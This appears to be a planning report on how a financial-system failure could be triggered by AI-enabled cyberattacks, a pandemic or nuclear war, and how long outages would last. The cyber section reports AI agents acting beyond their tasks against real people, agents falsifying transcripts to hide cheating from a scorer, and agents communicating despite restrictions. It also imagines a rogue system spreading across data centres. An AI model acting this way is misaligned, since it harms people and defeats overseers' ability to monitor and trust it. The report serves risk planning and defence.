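Many banks buy technology from the same few companies. In this variant, a criminal group uses an AI model to break into one of these suppliers on a Monday, and the supplier shuts down its machines to limit the damage. Banks holding 30 percent of the country's accounts go offline. The supplier expels the intruders by Friday, spends ten days rebuilding and checking its systems, and reconnects the banks one at a time over the next three weeks. Every balance is still correct, but customers of the last bank to return have gone five weeks, including at least one payday, without access to their money.

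There is good evidence that current models can carry out the break-in. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks for them to attack. In April 2026 a model completed its simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December those two OpenAI models had taken control of a much harder network, in which AISI had not planted a way in. They did so without human help in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

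The attempts were also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, a group could make a thousand attempts on different companies for $168,000, and would need only one to succeed against an important supplier.

However, the test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop them from helping with attacks. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI. It was small, had no real users, and ran software without the latest security updates. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Zorz lists these caveats but adds that a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

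For a planner, the missing security team is the most important of these conditions. Large banks and their suppliers pay people to watch for intruders around the clock, and those people may stop a model that needs fifteen hours before it finishes. The narrow goal also matters, because the models only had to gain control of one part of the network, which they did. They did not have to keep a company's computers down for weeks while its staff tried to restore them.

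The South Korean attacks are the best evidence that AI-assisted hackers can reach many financial firms in a short time. Smalley describes them as the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. They came to light on 30 September. A week later, they were known to have affected at least seven institutions and 68,000 people. By 14 October, the count had risen to 16 firms and about 100,000 personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). Regulators had by then reviewed 555 firms and found security deficiencies at 130.

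Lee (2026), in *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks*, reports that the attacks affected about 25,000 people at Shinhan Bank, 119 at KB Kookmin and 89 at Hana. Regulators were investigating weaknesses in the banks' internal support systems. The reported harm was to privacy, as the hackers obtained names, phone numbers, incomes and borrowing histories. That is serious for the customers, but an intruder who can copy a customer list cannot necessarily stop a payment, because banks commonly run their payment systems separately from those that support their staff.

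The break-in in the supplier variant is therefore plausible, and a planner can defend the assumption that several banks go down together. A five-week outage is harder to defend. The best reason to plan for one is that a supplier with many clients has to restore them in some order, and the last banks will wait much longer than the engineers' first estimate.

### Someone alters the records

A bank notices that a few hundred customers' balances don't match their statements. It cannot tell when the alterations began, and any backup made since then may contain them. It closes to investigate. Other banks, which have exchanged payments with it every day, begin to wonder whether their own records are accurate.

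Suppose the bank has five million accounts and the intruder has changed one in a thousand. Only 5,000 balances are wrong, but until the bank knows which ones, it cannot assure any customer that their balance is right. A small amount of damage can therefore close the whole bank, whereas a supplier failure has to be large to do the same.

How long the closure lasts depends mostly on the date of the first alteration. If the bank knows it, staff can restore the last clean copy and re-enter everything since. If the alterations might go back 60 days, and the bank handles three million transactions a day, it has 180 million transactions to compare with outside evidence such as other banks' records. Suppose that computers can match 99 percent of them automatically and a clerk needs ten minutes for each of the rest:

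1.8 million transactions × 10 minutes = 300,000 hours of work

A thousand clerks working eight-hour days would need 37.5 working days, or about seven and a half weeks. If the bank could show that nothing had changed until five days ago, the same clerks would finish in just over three days. If computers could match 99.9 percent instead of 99, the clerks would need under four days even for the full 60 days. A planner who wants to improve a single number in this variant should start with how precisely the bank can date an intrusion.

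There is less evidence for this variant than for the others. None of the reports on the South Korean attacks or the Hugging Face break-in describes anybody changing a bank balance. The closest evidence is that the Hugging Face agents had researched how to falsify the transcripts of their own actions to hide evidence of cheating from the scorer. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. A test transcript is very different from a bank's ledger, but investigators use logs to work out when an intruder arrived, and an intruder who can falsify them makes the search for the last clean copy much longer.

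A bank's books are also harder to falsify convincingly than this variant might suggest. When a customer pays a plumber, the customer's bank, the plumber's bank and any network connecting them each record the payment, and the plumber has an invoice. An intruder who changes one of these records creates a mismatch with the others, which is how the bank in the example noticed the problem. The bank can also use the records held elsewhere to rebuild its own, so the table allows four months for recovery instead of treating the records as permanently lost.

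### Trust goes first

A disclosure in December 2026 made it easier to imagine a loss of trust that begins without any damage. Banks use cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes, to keep messages private and to prove that a payment instruction came from the account holder. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in part of the cryptography that internet security relies on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have existed for as long as the methods have.

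If someone published a practical way to exploit such a weakness, a bank could receive a correctly formed instruction and be unable to tell whether its customer had sent it. The sensible response would be to stop accepting instructions of that kind, even if nobody had yet forged one. Payments would then stop even though every machine still worked and every balance was correct.

The companies say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards, which use different mathematics. Both plan to move their systems to those standards by the middle of 2027. They have restricted access to the findings and are keeping their methods private. This is prudent, but it means a bank's planner cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are or which systems they affect. The statement is good evidence that this kind of trigger is possible, but it gives no reason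 to expect one soon.

A useful plan would cover what a bank does if a practical attack becomes public before the bank has finished changing over. A bank halfway through could keep running the half of its systems it had already changed, but one that hadn't begun would have to rely on branches, paper and telephone calls until it finished the change.

### The response stops the payments

In the third variant, a rogue system is running in data centres in several places, and the authorities order the operators to disconnect the centres. This disrupts banks even though nobody has attacked them, because some keep their computers in the same buildings and others depend on the same networks. The authorities take two weeks to satisfy themselves that no copies of the system are still running, then reconnect everything in stages over another four weeks.

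AISI responded to losing control of AI agents in 2026 by stopping work and restricting connections, though on a far smaller scale. In August it reported that agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. It paused its riskiest tests and could resume most of its evaluations only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Its changes in the meantime included tighter controls on internet access and monitoring of tests as they run.

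AISI's incident was one of several. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had got into real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Getting into an outside system still falls far short of running in several data centres at once.

In AISI's case the precaution lasted at least a month, and a testing body can stop for a month without anyone missing a meal. A payment system cannot, so the authorities would have to decide how much checking is enough. One more day of checking is worth its cost as long as:

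Reduction in the chance of a return × cost of a return > cost of one more day without payments

If a day without payments costs the country $5 billion and a return of the rogue system would cost $200 billion, another day is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a return by more than 2.5 percentage points. The daily cost rises as households and firms use up their reserves, which pushes the authorities towards reconnecting early. But if they thought a return might mean losing control for good, almost any reduction in that chance would justify another day, and they could reasonably keep payments down for months. This variant has the widest range of possible durations of the three, because the length of the shutdown depends on officials' fears as much as on engineering.

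Their fears would be hard to confirm or rule out. The agents in OpenAI's test sent more than 70,000 messages and files even though they were supposed to be unable to communicate. METR had over a thousand transcripts and OpenAI's cooperation, but its data still missed a small fraction of the activity. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Investigators facing a system that had spread on purpose would have worse data and less time.

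A government can also do more in advance about this variant than about the others, because it decides whether to order the stop. An order to disconnect a building could exempt the few connections needed for settlement between banks, if someone has already identified them and checked that they are safe to leave on. Officials drawing up the list during the emergency would probably disconnect too much. The variant must also end with the rogue system contained, because the planning case excludes a permanent loss of control.

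### The case for defence

Defenders have the same models as attackers, and they can start first. A bank can run a capable model against its own network, fix what it finds and run it again, at a trivial cost to the bank. Software companies are already doing this on a large scale. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that AI lets people find and fix vulnerabilities "faster than ever". Major suppliers were fixing hundreds in a single update, and the maintainers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. An industry letter that The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August made the same case, but also predicted more frequent and more complex attacks.

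Horne was nevertheless warning of a rise in incidents. His colleague Dave Chismon argued in September, as Martin reported, that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. A criminal doesn't much mind if his AI agent crashes the bank computers it is exploring, but a bank that lets an agent rewrite its payment software overnight could cause the outage it was trying to prevent. Updates also protect only the organizations that install them, and a bank may need weeks to test one.

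By late November the same agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Until the autumn there had been some grounds for optimism, because software companies were fixing flaws at a record rate and attacks had not risen to match. The agency added that none of the weaknesses the attackers were exploiting were new, so a bank that keeps its systems up to date is less exposed than firms like the 130 Korean ones with deficiencies.

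Faster repair matters even more once an attack has succeeded, because it shortens the time without payments. In the altered-records example, raising the share of transactions that computers can match from 99 to 99.9 percent cut the clerks' work by nine-tenths. Current models might do this matching well, but METR's difficulties with its AI helpers are a reason to test models on it before a crisis. A model that matched transactions wrongly would add new errors to the ledger, which the bank would have to undo along with the original alterations.

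### Two common mistakes

Some planners assume an attacker who can do anything. Such an attacker would defeat every backup and every rule book, so the exercise ends with nothing to prepare. Current systems are well short of that. The security company Irregular tests models against real software and hardware, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the results by difficulty:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
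|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the bottom row are a good reason not to assume an all-powerful attacker, but it would be unwise to rely on them for long, because the success rate on hard challenges in the rows above more than doubled from one model to the next. A better approach is to list what the attacker cannot do, such as reach a copy of the records that has no connection to any network, and to review the list every six months. A limit that depends on a model's lack of skill may be gone by the next release. A copy on a disconnected disk in a locked room should last longer as a safeguard, since software cannot reach it unless somebody connects the disk.

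The other mistake is to count an event as evidence about AI before anyone has shown that AI was involved. In the autumn of 2026, unknown attackers raised the temperature of refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets, spoiling food and starting fires. The head of one chain, Intermarché, put its losses at tens of millions of euros in a single day. Landymore (2026), in *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping*, acknowledges that nobody has confirmed a role for AI but thinks it likely that the attackers used it to some degree, because so many programmers do. That may be right, but by the same reasoning almost every future cyberattack would count as an AI attack, and the label would be useless to planners. They need to know whether the attackers could have done the same damage without AI, and nobody has published evidence either way.

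A planner who counts the attack on the supermarkets as an AI incident will overestimate how often AI causes disasters and may spend money on the wrong defences. The attack's effects are still worth studying. The shops could take payment but had less food to sell, which is the reverse of the planning case, where finance fails and physical infrastructure survives. A grocer whose refrigerators and card terminals failed in the same week would need a plan for both.

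## Specifying a biological trigger: a released pathogen

A pathogen harms people without damaging buildings, power lines, roads or machines, so of all the triggers, a severe pandemic best fits the assumption that infrastructure survives. It is a weaker fit for financial failure, because the banks' computers would still work and every balance would still be correct. A planner therefore has to explain why payments would stop. They didn't stop during COVID-19, so the pandemic in the scenario has to be considerably worse.

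### Deaths, illness, time and absence

A planner can specify the trigger with four numbers, without specifying the disease. The base version assumes that 1 percent of the population dies within a year, 30 percent fall ill, illness comes in two waves of eight weeks each, and half of all staff are away from work at each peak. Worldwide, 1 percent is about 80 million deaths, between the simulated tolls in two well-known exercises. Event 201, held in 2019, ended with 65 million deaths after 18 months, according to RallyPoint's *The Event 201 scenario*. PreventionWeb describes the other, Clade X, in which 150 million people died within a year.

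If half the staff stayed at home, most of them would be looking after relatives, minding children whose schools had closed, or staying away out of fear. The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC), a US industry group, expected each wave to last six to eight weeks, with illness keeping 20 to 30 percent of staff away at some point but only 10 to 15 percent on any given day. Governments decide when schools close, so they partly control how much absence banks have to plan for.

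The other way an outbreak harms banks is by cutting their customers' incomes. A restaurant that closes stops paying its waiters, its landlord and its bank. The waiters miss their rent and the landlord misses a mortgage payment, so the bank receives less money in the same weeks that nervous customers want to withdraw more.

### Whether AI makes a release more likely

A release could be an accident or an attack. AI might make an attack more likely by helping people who lack training. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on language models and biosecurity, the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts expected this after 2030, but testing in 2025 showed that a model had already done it. The experts thought that safeguards on models, combined with screening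 of orders for synthetic genetic material, would bring the risk back down to about 0.4 percent.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

Sceptics answer that laboratory work takes hands-on skill that a chatbot can't supply. The best evidence for their view is a randomized trial with 153 novices, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). About 5 percent of the participants with AI models completed a series of laboratory tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of those who had only the internet. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a real effect. The result is a fair reason to doubt that mid-2025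 models greatly improved a novice's chances, but it is weak evidence about today's models, which are much stronger.

Much of this dispute concerns events far smaller than the trigger. The survey asked about epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, and the base version of the trigger kills 800 times that number. Using 1.5 percent a year as the chance of the planning case would therefore overstate it, probably by a lot.

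### The rush for cash in March 2020

Markets reacted to COVID-19 in two stages. From late February 2020, investors sold shares and bought government bonds, as frightened investors usually do. In mid-March they started selling the bonds as well. The Financial Stability Board coordinates the world's financial regulators, and its *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020) calls this second stage the "dash for cash". Companies and households wanted cash because they feared losing their income, investment funds needed it to repay departing investors, and traders needed it to put up more collateral as prices swung.

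The sale of US government bonds, known as Treasuries, was alarming because banks, companies and governments hold them as emergency savings, assuming they can sell them quickly and cheaply. Brookings' *How did COVID-19 disrupt the market for U.S. Treasury debt* puts the total value of Treasuries in April 2020 at $18 trillion, of which foreign holders, mostly central banks, had nearly $7 trillion. In March, foreign holders sold almost $300 billion more than they bought. Hedge funds and similar investors closed out nearly $90 billion of bets made with borrowed money.

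Logan (2020), a senior official at the New York Federal Reserve, adds in the speech *Treasury Market Liquidity and Early Lessons from the Pandemic Shock* that American mutual funds sold almost $200 billion of Treasuries in the first quarter. Dealers, who buy from sellers and hold the bonds until a buyer appears, already had unusually large stocks and struggled to take more. For older Treasuries, which trade less often, the gap between the buying and selling price grew to almost 30 times its normal size. Shares were also falling, and on 16 March the main US index lost 12 percent, its worst day since 1987. Companies that could no longer borrow in the markets drew on their credit lines at banks.

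Central banks ended the rush by buying bonds. From 13 March to 10 June, the Federal Reserve bought about $1.6 trillion of Treasuries and $700 billion of mortgage-backed bonds. It also made dollars cheaper for five foreign central banks to borrow, and opened the same arrangement to nine more. The promise of purchases also helped. Companies' borrowing costs began to fall on 23 March, when the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy corporate bonds, although it did not start buying them in the market until 12 May.

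People also wanted banknotes, though mainly to keep. In the week of 16 to 22 March, central banks in the euro area issued €18.8 billion more in notes than they took back, according to the Banque de France. Households withdrew extra money before the lockdowns, banks stocked up in case deliveries stopped, and closed shops had little cash to deposit. DNB's *Sharp fall in banknote circulation due to COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the number of euro notes in circulation grew by 10 percent over the year, the largest annual increase ever. Yet Dutch shoppers used cash for only about 20 percent of their purchases in shops, down from 32 percent in 2019. The ECB (2021) attributes the long rise in euro notes, despite their declining use in payments, to savings and demand from abroad.

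That pattern is a problem for the planning case, in which shops would need notes to circulate. People are least willing to spend the notes they rush to withdraw, so a central bank could print a great many notes and shops could still run short.

### Why the system held

The Financial Stability Board attributes the banks' resilience to the extra capital and liquidity they had built up since the 2008 crisis. It also thinks it "highly likely" that the stress would have worsened significantly without the central banks. Both explanations are convincing, but the rescue also depended on working payment systems, correct records and enough healthy people to run them. The Federal Reserve paid for the bonds it bought by adding to banks' reserve balances, which takes a ledger and somebody to operate it. Even with most market staff well and working from home, more trades than usual failed to settle on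 time.

March 2020 is therefore strong evidence that central banks can stop a panic in the bond market by creating money to buy bonds, but much weaker evidence that they could do so in a pandemic that empties the offices where people carry out those purchases. Some of the bond market's weaknesses also remain. In a later review, the Financial Stability Board found that dealers had less capacity to hold bonds relative to the volume of trading, especially under stress, and that other traders did not seem to make up the difference.

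### What failed with half the staff missing

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The FBIIC/FSSCC Pandemic Flu Exercise of 2007* (2008) describes a three-week exercise in which the US financial sector simulated a 12-week pandemic wave. More than 2,700 organizations registered. The organizers chose letters of the alphabet, and employees at every rank whose surnames began with those letters counted as absent and could not work from home. Absence began at 25 percent, peaked at 49 percent and fell back to 35 percent. In the scenario, some cities also had daily two-hour power cuts, home internet ran at half its normal speed, and armoured vans could not meet the demand for cash deliveries.

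At the peak, only 60 percent of cash machines were working, and the outside firms that banks relied on to refill and repair them were also short of staff. More than 40 percent of the banks and credit unions expected a quarter to half of their branches to be closed. Among large securities firms, 88 percent expected to finish the day's settlement at least two hours late, and about a quarter of those expected a delay of more than four hours. Late loan payments materially affected liquidity at 40 percent of the banks and credit unions. Most planned to draw on existing credit lines, but the lenders providing that credit would also have borrowers paying late.

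The Treasury concluded that the sector would "continue to operate and cope". It found little effect on some operations at 25 percent absence, and generally at 35 percent too, at least for short periods. A simple model shows why trouble can arrive late and then grow quickly. If *k* people can each do an essential task, and each is absent with probability *a*, then:

Chance that nobody can do the task = *a*ᵏ

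Suppose a bank has 50 such tasks and five trained people for each. If 25 percent of staff are absent, the chance that at least one task has nobody to do it is about 5 percent. That chance rises to 23 percent at 35 percent absence and 76 percent at 49 percent absence. With eight trained people for each task, the chance at 49 percent absence drops to 15 percent. Because colleagues infect one another, real absences cluster, so the bank would also have to keep some of the eight in a different building.

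The Treasury's conclusion is probably too optimistic. The firms volunteered and assessed themselves. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's earlier media briefing, *FBIIC/FSSCC Pandemic Flu Exercise* (2007), reported that 36 percent had no plan for a pandemic and that, after the exercise, only 12 percent rated their plans very effective. The exercise stopped after one wave, and 57 percent of participants had no plan for a second. It also did not examine whether healthy employees would be willing to come to work.

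Life insurers' answers are the clearest sign of overconfidence. Only 13 percent thought an extra seven deaths per 1,000 policies would significantly affect their ability to maintain minimum capital. New York State's insurance regulator had separately surveyed the insurers it regulates and found that deaths on that scale would make a significant number of them insolvent.

Event 201 assumed more deaths but tested much less of the financial system. Diplomatic Courier's *A Global Health Crisis in Four Parts* describes a board of 15 leaders from government, business and public health who were given four subjects to discuss, one of which was finance and economic fallout. One problem is how poorer countries would pay for their response. A fact sheet from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022), one of the hosts, notes that in October 2018 the World Bank had $2.6 billion left to spend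 on crises in the poorest countries. That is less than 0.2 percent of what the Federal Reserve later spent on Treasuries in three months. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had about $1 trillion to lend, but only for temporary shortages of foreign currency and only to countries that it expected to repay, and it usually negotiated conditions first. Unless those rules changed, many governments could not or would not borrow from it for a pandemic.

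The 1918 influenza provides a check on the economic side of these scenarios. The economists Robert Barro, José Ursúa and Joanna Weng estimated in 2020 that it killed about 2 percent of the world's population and reduced output in a typical country by about 6 percent. In the 2007 exercise, US output fell only 1.5 percent below its earlier level, which looks too mild. In October 2020 the IMF projected a 4.4 percent fall in world output for that year, although COVID-19 had killed a far smaller share of people than the 1918 influenza. Lost income evidently depends on closures and caution as well as deaths. A 6 percent fall is a severe recession, but banks can get through one with government help. If 1 percent of the population died, the economic loss alone would probably not stop payments, so the base version needs staff absences to stop them.

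### From 1 percent to 10 and 50

More deaths change the kind of plan needed as well as its size. The table assumes a country where 1 percent of people die in an ordinary year. It also assumes that the bank from the earlier example, which has $95 million in loans and assets that exceed its liabilities by $10 million, recovers half of what each dead borrower owed.

| | 1% die | 10% die | 50% die |
|---|---|---|---|
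| Deaths if worldwide | 80 million | 800 million | 4 billion |
| Extra estates to settle, in ordinary years' worth | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Couples who both die, if deaths are independent | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 4 |
| Bank's loss on dead borrowers' loans | $0.5 million | $4.75 million | $23.75 million |

If 1 percent of people die, the plan mostly concerns the survivors. If one surviving borrower in ten also defaults, and the bank again recovers half, it loses another $4.7 million, about ten times its loss on loans to borrowers who died. Postponing loan payments and replacing lost wages would therefore help the bank more than any measure dealing with inheritance. Life insurance is the exception, because ten deaths per 1,000 people is more than the level that alarmed New York's regulator, and some insurers could fail if their customers died at the same rate as everyone else. Families would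 also need a way to withdraw modest sums from a dead relative's account before the courts had settled the estate.

If 10 percent of people die, the same rate of default among survivors brings the bank's total loss to about $9 million, nearly all of its capital. The government would have to put money into most banks and decide how much of the insurers' promises to honour. Courts would face ten extra years' worth of estates and could not examine each one, so a simple rule, such as giving the closest surviving relative provisional control, would have to replace the usual procedure. Firms would need deputies with authority to pay wages, because in many small businesses the only person who could approve a payment would be dead.

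At 50 percent mortality, the bank owes $13.75 million more than it owns, even if every surviving borrower pays. Half of the people named in its records are dead, and so are many of their heirs. Even if the records are intact, people would then have no agreed account of who owns what, which is the mark of a collapse.

One remedy is to set the debts of the dead against their savings. If the dead owned half of the bank's $95 million in deposits, cancelling 29 percent of their half would make the bank solvent again. A government could start with accounts with no living heir, but it would have to decide how long to wait for relatives to come forward, and it would make mistakes.

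### If half the population died

A plan for 50 percent deaths is useful only if the survivors can keep a society going. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez examines this case, in which four billion people survive, infrastructure is undamaged and the climate is normal. Her best guess is that some regions would keep food, water and power running, because four billion people have a great deal of knowledge and labour. Most of the experts she consulted thought it exceedingly unlikely that these systems would fail everywhere.

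She then asks what would happen if they did. Shops, warehouses and fuel tanks would still be full, giving survivors a "grace period" to learn to farm, fish and hunt. She roughly estimates that the stocks would last billions of people several months to a year. She expects violent competition over the stocks to leave 10 to 100 million people, who might live on what remained for a year to more than a decade. After that, up to 10 million could live by hunting and gathering, or hundreds of millions by advanced subsistence farming.

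Rodriguez concludes that extinction would be "exceedingly unlikely". She calculates that if the survivors formed 400 separate groups of 10 million, and each group had a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would do so is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or less than 2 percent. As she acknowledges, this assumes that the groups' fates are independent, but a pathogen that kept returning could strike many of them at once.

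Her estimate of the stocks also assumes that people eat the food before it spoils, and she calls the sources for it particularly poor. Another reason for doubt is that well-equipped European explorers, lacking local knowledge, starved in places where local people lived comfortably. She replies that survivors would have libraries, modern tools and subsistence farmers to learn from. That is a good argument against extinction, since only a small fraction of humanity would need to survive, but it is a much weaker argument that the average city dweller would.

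Some of the people she cites, including Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding after a collapse, think that civilization could well collapse if 50 percent of people or fewer died. One expert told her of a hypothesis that the economy would fail once 40 percent of people had died or stopped working, though she could not find it in writing. Participants in the 2007 exercise expected to keep operating even with 49 percent of staff absent, but those staff would return within weeks, unlike workers who had died.

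Her best guess that some regions would keep running is important to the planning case. If systems failed everywhere and the population fell from four billion to 100 million or fewer, humanity would survive but nearly everyone would be dead. The planning case requires most people to live, so 50 percent deaths is already at its limit, and a plan for that level makes sense only where water, power and food supplies still work.

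## Specifying a nuclear trigger: where the assumption of surviving infrastructure is weakest

Of all the triggers, a nuclear one fits the planning case worst, because nuclear weapons destroy power stations, roads and factories as well as killing people. Finance can fail with physical infrastructure intact only in places the weapons miss. These could be most of a country that suffers a single detonation, the untouched regions of a country that suffers dozens, or a country that stays out of the war.

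### What still stands

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, proposes that researchers model four sizes of war: a single detonation, and wars with 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. The first and last variants below use the two smallest sizes, and the middle variant is an assumption.

| | Limited strike | Unstruck region | Country outside the war |
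|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | One weapon hits one city | Dozens of weapons hit other parts of the country, mainly military sites | Two other countries use 150 weapons on each other |
| What stands | Everything beyond the city and its fallout | Local farms, factories and roads, and power if the grid holds | All physical infrastructure |
| What finance loses | Any bank head office, data centre or clearing house in the city | Head offices, and possibly the central bank and government | Foreign banks, markets, insurers and suppliers |
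| What ends the case | More strikes | Fallout, or a lack of fuel and parts | Failed harvests |

A nuclear attack can make infrastructure unusable without destroying it. Radioactive fallout can keep workers out of an undamaged factory for months, and a detonation high above the Earth could disable electronics over a wide area. *Global Nuclear Effects* (Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams, 2025) describes a US commission's 2008 finding that a high-altitude attack would push people into using cash, and eventually into barter if repairs were slow. Such an attack would fall outside the planning case, because the power would fail along with the cash machines.

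### Whether AI makes a nuclear crisis more dangerous

In a crisis between nuclear powers, each side may want to strike first because it fears that the other is about to. Strategists call this crisis instability, and it resembles a bank run. AI could make it worse by raising a false alarm, giving leaders less time to check whether an alarm is real, or helping one side find weapons that the other relies on keeping hidden.

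These mechanisms are plausible, but there is little evidence for them. Stoutland and colleagues assert that emerging technologies will keep increasing nuclear risks but do not explain how. They discuss AI directly mainly because banks and industry increasingly depend on it, and therefore on electricity and data centres. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there is no record from which to estimate AI's contribution. A planner can reasonably treat AI as a reason the risk may be rising but has no basis for quantifying the increase, and the preparations are the same whatever started the war.

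### The attacks that Congress studied in 1979

*The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, is the best-known attempt to describe the aftermath. It examines four Soviet attacks on the United States and the matching American attacks. It assumes that nobody evacuated the cities beforehand and that the war ended after the attack. Its casualty calculations generally place people at home, where the census counted them.

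| Target | Early deaths | Economic damage | Prospects for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One city (Detroit or Leningrad) | 220,000 to 2.5 million | The city itself | The rest of the country can help |
| US oil refineries, with 10 missiles | About 5 million | 64% of refining capacity | Possible, with great hardship for years |
| US missile silos and bases | Up to 20 million | Little direct blast damage, widespread fallout | The economy recovers in the long run |
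| US military and economic targets, with thousands of warheads | 70 to 160 million | Enormous | In doubt |

An attack on missile silos and bases comes closest to the planning case for a country under attack. Most factories would survive, and crews could in principle decontaminate almost all areas within a few months. But OTA judged in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (Atomic Archive's online edition) that replacing the people killed would still take some decades.

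The refinery attack shows why counting surviving buildings can mislead planners. It would leave most American factories standing, but OTA asked what workers at a car plant or a roadside shop would do if there were virtually no petrol. Economic activity could halt even in a region far from any explosion that still had power, goods and healthy workers.

OTA described recovery as a race in which survivors live off stocks while they restore production. They win if production catches up with consumption and wear before the stocks run out. Suppose a region needs 100 units of goods a month and can make only 40 at first. If output rises by 5 units a month, the shortfalls add up to 390 units, so the region needs stocks worth about four months of consumption. If output rises by only 2.5 units a month, it needs seven and a half months' worth. A payments failure destroys nothing, but it slows the rise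 in output and so increases the stocks the region needs.

OTA would not predict who would win. After the largest attack, it expected the worst problems to be organizational, because people will not leave home to work without some security and some form of payment. In the text reproduced by Atomic Archive, OTA reasons that barter is inefficient, that paying people in ration cards needs a stronger government than the country would probably have, and that a working currency would be the best solution but hard to establish. Regions might issue their own money and trade with one another like foreign countries.

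Other Cold War studies were more confident. In a 1973 model by the economists Dresch and Baum, US output recovered to 80 percent of its earlier level within nine years of an attack with about 33,000 times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb. By contrast, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded in 1987 that even a limited attack on key industries could cripple the economy for decades. Stoutland and colleagues point out that most of the optimistic studies assumed working property rights, laws and markets. Those studies are therefore poor evidence about the planning case, which begins with the failure of some of these institutions.

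### Smoke, cold and famine

Global cooling caused by soot, which OTA did not foresee, now dominates the debate. If enough soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, above the weather, it blocks sunlight and cools the whole planet. In 2007 the climate scientist Alan Robock and his colleagues calculated that five million tonnes of soot, from a war between India and Pakistan with 100 small weapons, would cool the world by about 1.25°C. For a war between the United States and Russia, they assumed 150 million tonnes and calculated a cooling of 7 to 8°C. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and others estimated that famine could kill more than two billion people after a larger war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia.

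The main dispute is over how high the soot would rise. Rain and other processes remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere can stay for years. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, led by Jon Reisner, simulated the fires from the 100-weapon war. They produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below Robock's figure, but the vast majority stayed low enough for the weather to remove it, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. Robock's group replied that the area Reisner's team modelled had too little to burn.

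The disagreement matters so much because the amount of soot in the stratosphere is a product:

Soot that reaches the stratosphere = material burned × share that becomes soot × share that rises high enough

In an example with invented numbers, 250 million tonnes of material burn and 2 percent becomes soot, so the fires produce five million tonnes of soot. If all of it reaches the stratosphere, the result is Robock's smaller case. If a tenth does, the amount is half a million tonnes. Because the estimate multiplies these three quantities, an error by a factor of two in each could make it eight times too high or too low.

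The National Academies found that urban fires, the smoke they produce and the height it reaches are all poorly understood, and that many earlier studies used simplistic assumptions about height. They also criticized studies that assumed tens of thousands of warheads, far more than today's stockpiles. They did no modelling of their own and did not settle the dispute. How much hunger the cold would cause is also uncertain. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, an online essay, notes that crop models are not calibrated for the dim light of a nuclear winter, and researchers were still growing plants in chambers to find out how they would respond.

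A large exchange falls outside the planning case in either of two ways. The first is destruction in the countries attacked. OTA's upper estimate was that 77 percent of Americans would die within 30 days, and the survivors would have lost much of their industry. The second is famine elsewhere. If five billion people starved, most of humanity would be dead even though power stations still stood on several continents. If the Los Alamos result holds for larger wars, it would rule out the famine but not the destruction. The regional war is harder to classify. Two billion deaths would leave three-quarters of humanity alive, and many unstruck countries would have working infrastructure but a failed harvest. They would need to buy food abroad just as foreign payments stopped.

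### A country outside the war

New Zealand is a good test case because it is remote, has no nuclear weapons and can feed itself in ordinary years. Stoutland and colleagues cite a 2024 Toda Peace Institute brief, which found that losing trade, finance, energy and digital services would severely strain even such a country. They also note that researchers have done little modelling of countries outside a war. The sequence below is therefore based on how payments work and has not been checked by simulation.

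Suppose a New Zealand importer owes $1 million for medicine. The supplier wants US dollars, so the importer's bank pays through its account at a bank in New York. If the war has destroyed the New York bank's offices and computers, the payment stops there. The importer may have plenty of New Zealand dollars, and domestic payments may still work if the systems that run them are in the country, but neither gets US dollars to the supplier.

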